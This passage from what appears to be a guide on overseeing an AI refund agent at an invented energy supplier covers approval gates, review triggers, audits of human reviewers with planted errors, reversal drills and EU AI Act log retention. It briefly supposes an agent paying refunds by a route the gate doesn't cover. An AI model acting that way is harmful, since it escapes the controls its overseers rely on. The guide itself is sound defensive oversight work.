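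According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, limits permission to edit files to one session, but approval of an operating system command is permanent for that command or project. The software can still ask again if a later command looks suspicious, even if the user has already approved the pattern. Permanent approval saves many prompts in software development, where a programmer may run the same harmless command all day. For payments, session approval is the better model because nobody has a reason to review an approval that never expires.

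### When to review a record

The supplier needs to review its thresholds after known changes and also on a schedule, to catch changes that build up unnoticed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to update their impact assessments on a schedule and when a system's functions or scope change. The directive itself has a two-year review period, and the government's chief information officer can request an earlier review, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

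IMDA recommends defining in advance which events will trigger a review. Its examples are technical (a new model or a modified tool), environmental (a change in the business), performance-related (unusual or worsening behaviour) and regulatory. The depth of the review depends on the change. Refining a prompt may need only a light review, while switching to a new model or giving the system more autonomy may need a full one. If a critical change affects high-stakes decisions, the organisation may have to reassess the risk immediately.

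For the supplier's refund record, the events might look like this:

| Event | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| New model | How fast it issues refunds and how often they are wrong |
| New tool or permission | Whether the agent can now pay a refund by a route the gate doesn't cover |
| Failed reversal | The undo route; raise the class the same day |
| Near miss | Why the earlier safeguards let the mistake through |
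| Specialist leaves | Who can still carry out the reversal, and how long it takes them |
| Change in the law | The reporting duty, and the rules for recalling payments |

A refund's class can usually stay the same under a new model, but the £2,000 daily total may need to change, because a faster or less accurate model can issue more wrong refunds before anyone notices.

IMDA's treatment of prompt edits as minor changes needs some care. If someone adds one sentence telling the agent to pay credits to bank accounts instead of energy accounts, the supplier loses control of money it could previously have moved back in minutes. It would be safer to base the depth of review on what the agent will now do, however small the edit.

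Bristows recommends recording near misses, because incidents where a safeguard stopped an agent in time are some of the best evidence of where the boundary really lies. If the overnight check catches a refund of £410 that should have been £140, the supplier learns something about its agent without losing £270. But the check only provides that evidence if staff record the errors it catches rather than just correcting the amount.

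IMDA doesn't list a specialist's departure among its example triggers, but its advice on training explains why such a departure matters. As agents take over entry-level tasks, staff may forget, or never learn, how to do critical work by hand. Suppose the supplier's agent has corrected every routine bill for two years. A new clerk might then need three hours for a reversal that took an experienced colleague one, so the staff-hours figure would be wrong even though the software hadn't changed. The supplier could have clerks correct a few bills by hand each month to keep up their skills and provide fresh timings.

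Gradual losses like this are the reason for scheduled reviews. The supplier might review records every six months where the agent acts alone and every year where a clerk approves each action. It should spread out the expiry dates, because if all the records expired on the same morning, every action would go to the clerks at once.

### What to measure

IMDA recommends auditing human oversight with two indicators. The override rate is how often people reject or modify what the agent proposes, and a low rate may mean they approve everything. The response time is how long they take, and short times may point to fatigue or too much trust in the system. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's. It doesn't give a target for any of these, so the supplier has to work out what is normal.

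Two further measures test the records themselves. All the results below are invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated against actual hours | Actual hours divided by recorded hours, for each real reversal | 1.4 on average; 5 at worst | Replaces the estimate with the slowest case |
| Harder to undo than classed | Reversals that exceeded their class, divided by all reversals attempted | 3 of 20 | Raises those classes and checks similar entries |
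| Approvals refused or modified | Refusals and changes divided by all requests | 0 of 500 | Tests the reviewers |
| Time per approval | The median, and the share below 10 seconds | 6 seconds; 80% | Checks whether clerks opened the ledger |

The second measure should be calculated as a share of attempted reversals, not of all actions. Staff tried to reverse only 20 of the 40,000 actions, and three of those attempts (15%) went worse than they expected from the records. Dividing by all 40,000 actions would make the problem look trivial. The measure doesn't include mistakes that nobody found.

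A reviewer can have a very low override rate without being careless. In the earlier break-even example, 1% of actions were wrong and the reviewer caught 60% of those, so it would refuse only 0.6% of requests, or about three in 500, and approve the other 99.4%. The chance that this reviewer would refuse nothing is 0.994⁵⁰, or about 74%, for 50 requests and 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%, for 500. Fifty approvals in a row are therefore almost no evidence either way, but 500 in a row give the supplier good reason to investigate.

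Even then, the agent might have become more accurate. The supplier can check by mixing invented refunds with known errors into the queue, using dummy accounts so that no money can leave. All of these refunds are wrong, so the share that clerks refuse is a direct estimate of the share of all errors they catch.

Response times help explain the result. Comparing a refund with the ledger takes a minute or two, so a clerk who approves in six seconds can't have done it. A long response time is weaker evidence that the clerk did the comparison, because the clerk may have gone to lunch with the request open. If managers reward long times, clerks will learn to leave requests open. Differences between clerks can mislead when one of them gets all the difficult cases, so the supplier should assign requests at random before it compares clerks.

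### What drills can prove

A drill is a planned attempt to reverse an action by following the steps in its record. If a route fails with probability *f* each time, the chance that *n* drills all succeed is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A route that fails once in ten attempts will still pass ten drills in a row about 35% of the time. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *f*:

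*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Drills, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the thirty drills fails, the upper limit rises from about 10% to about 15%.

The supplier has time for thirty drills of cancelling a refund before release, which take three hours at six minutes each. Reversing a paid bill takes an hour, so thirty drills would take most of a clerk's week. The acceptable failure rate depends on what happens when the undo fails. If one cancellation in ten didn't work, the supplier would lose some refunds of up to £50. For a note about a ventilator, even 1% could be too high, and nobody is likely to run the 299 drills needed to show a rate that low, so the note should keep its approval gate.

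The formula assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real conditions. Waghmare and Sufi ran each of their 16 Git and SQLite recovery scenarios four times, but they count the result as 16 types of scenario, not 64 independent tests. If the same clerk at the supplier cancels thirty print jobs at 3 p.m., all thirty cancellations may succeed even though nobody with access is there at 4:45. The supplier should vary the time, the account and the person, preferably at random. It should also restart the count after any change that could affect the undo route.

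### How long to keep the logs

All of these measures depend on logs. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems in their work (deployers) to keep the logs that the systems generate automatically, as far as those logs are under their control (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the records those rules already require.

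The duty will start with the Act's other high-risk duties, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Systems already in use on those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. A company that expects to replace its agent's model shouldn't count on the exemption for existing systems.

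The invented supplier's billing agent probably falls outside the duty because it isn't a safety component. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* exclude software that forecasts energy demand and software that checks photographs of newly installed meters, and correcting bills is no closer to a safety function. If the supplier also used AI to judge customers' creditworthiness, it would have to check a different part of the law.

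Six months may be too short for the supplier's own purposes, because it can ask for the return of a mistaken SEPA refund for up to 13 months and would need the logs to show what went wrong. IMDA recommends preventing anyone from deleting the records of an agent's failures. Since the logs contain personal data, the supplier still has to set a date for deleting them and limit who can read them.

A log also needs to survive when somebody stops the agent. Bristows warns that killing the process, the quickest way to stop an agent, can erase its working memory, and recommends a stop control that saves this information first. IAPP adds that companies with a retention policy often can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The supplier could check by choosing a refund from five months ago and asking a clerk to find which version of the record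 applied and who approved the payment.

### Signs that the records no longer work

A staff-hours limit has no effect if the manager raises it after every breach. Suppose a clean-up at the supplier takes 19 hours and the manager raises the limit from 16 to 20. The next clean-up takes 23 hours, and the manager raises the limit to 24. A higher limit can be justified if the team has hired another clerk or has fewer complaints to handle. If the only figure that has changed is the size of the last accident, the approver should refuse the increase.

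Records can show that every refund was approved even when the clerks aren't checking them properly. If clerks approve 99.9% of refunds in a few seconds each and miss most of the planted errors, the supplier should strengthen the overnight check and treat refunds as unreviewed until the clerks start catching those errors.

Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that entries in their registry can go out of date when tools or deployments change, and the supplier's records will too. A daily script could find outdated records by comparing the date of each record's last review with the dates on which the agent's model, tools and permissions last changed. If the agent got a new payment tool in March and the refund record was last reviewed the previous November, the gate should treat the record as expired and send every refund to a clerk until somebody has tested the new tool.
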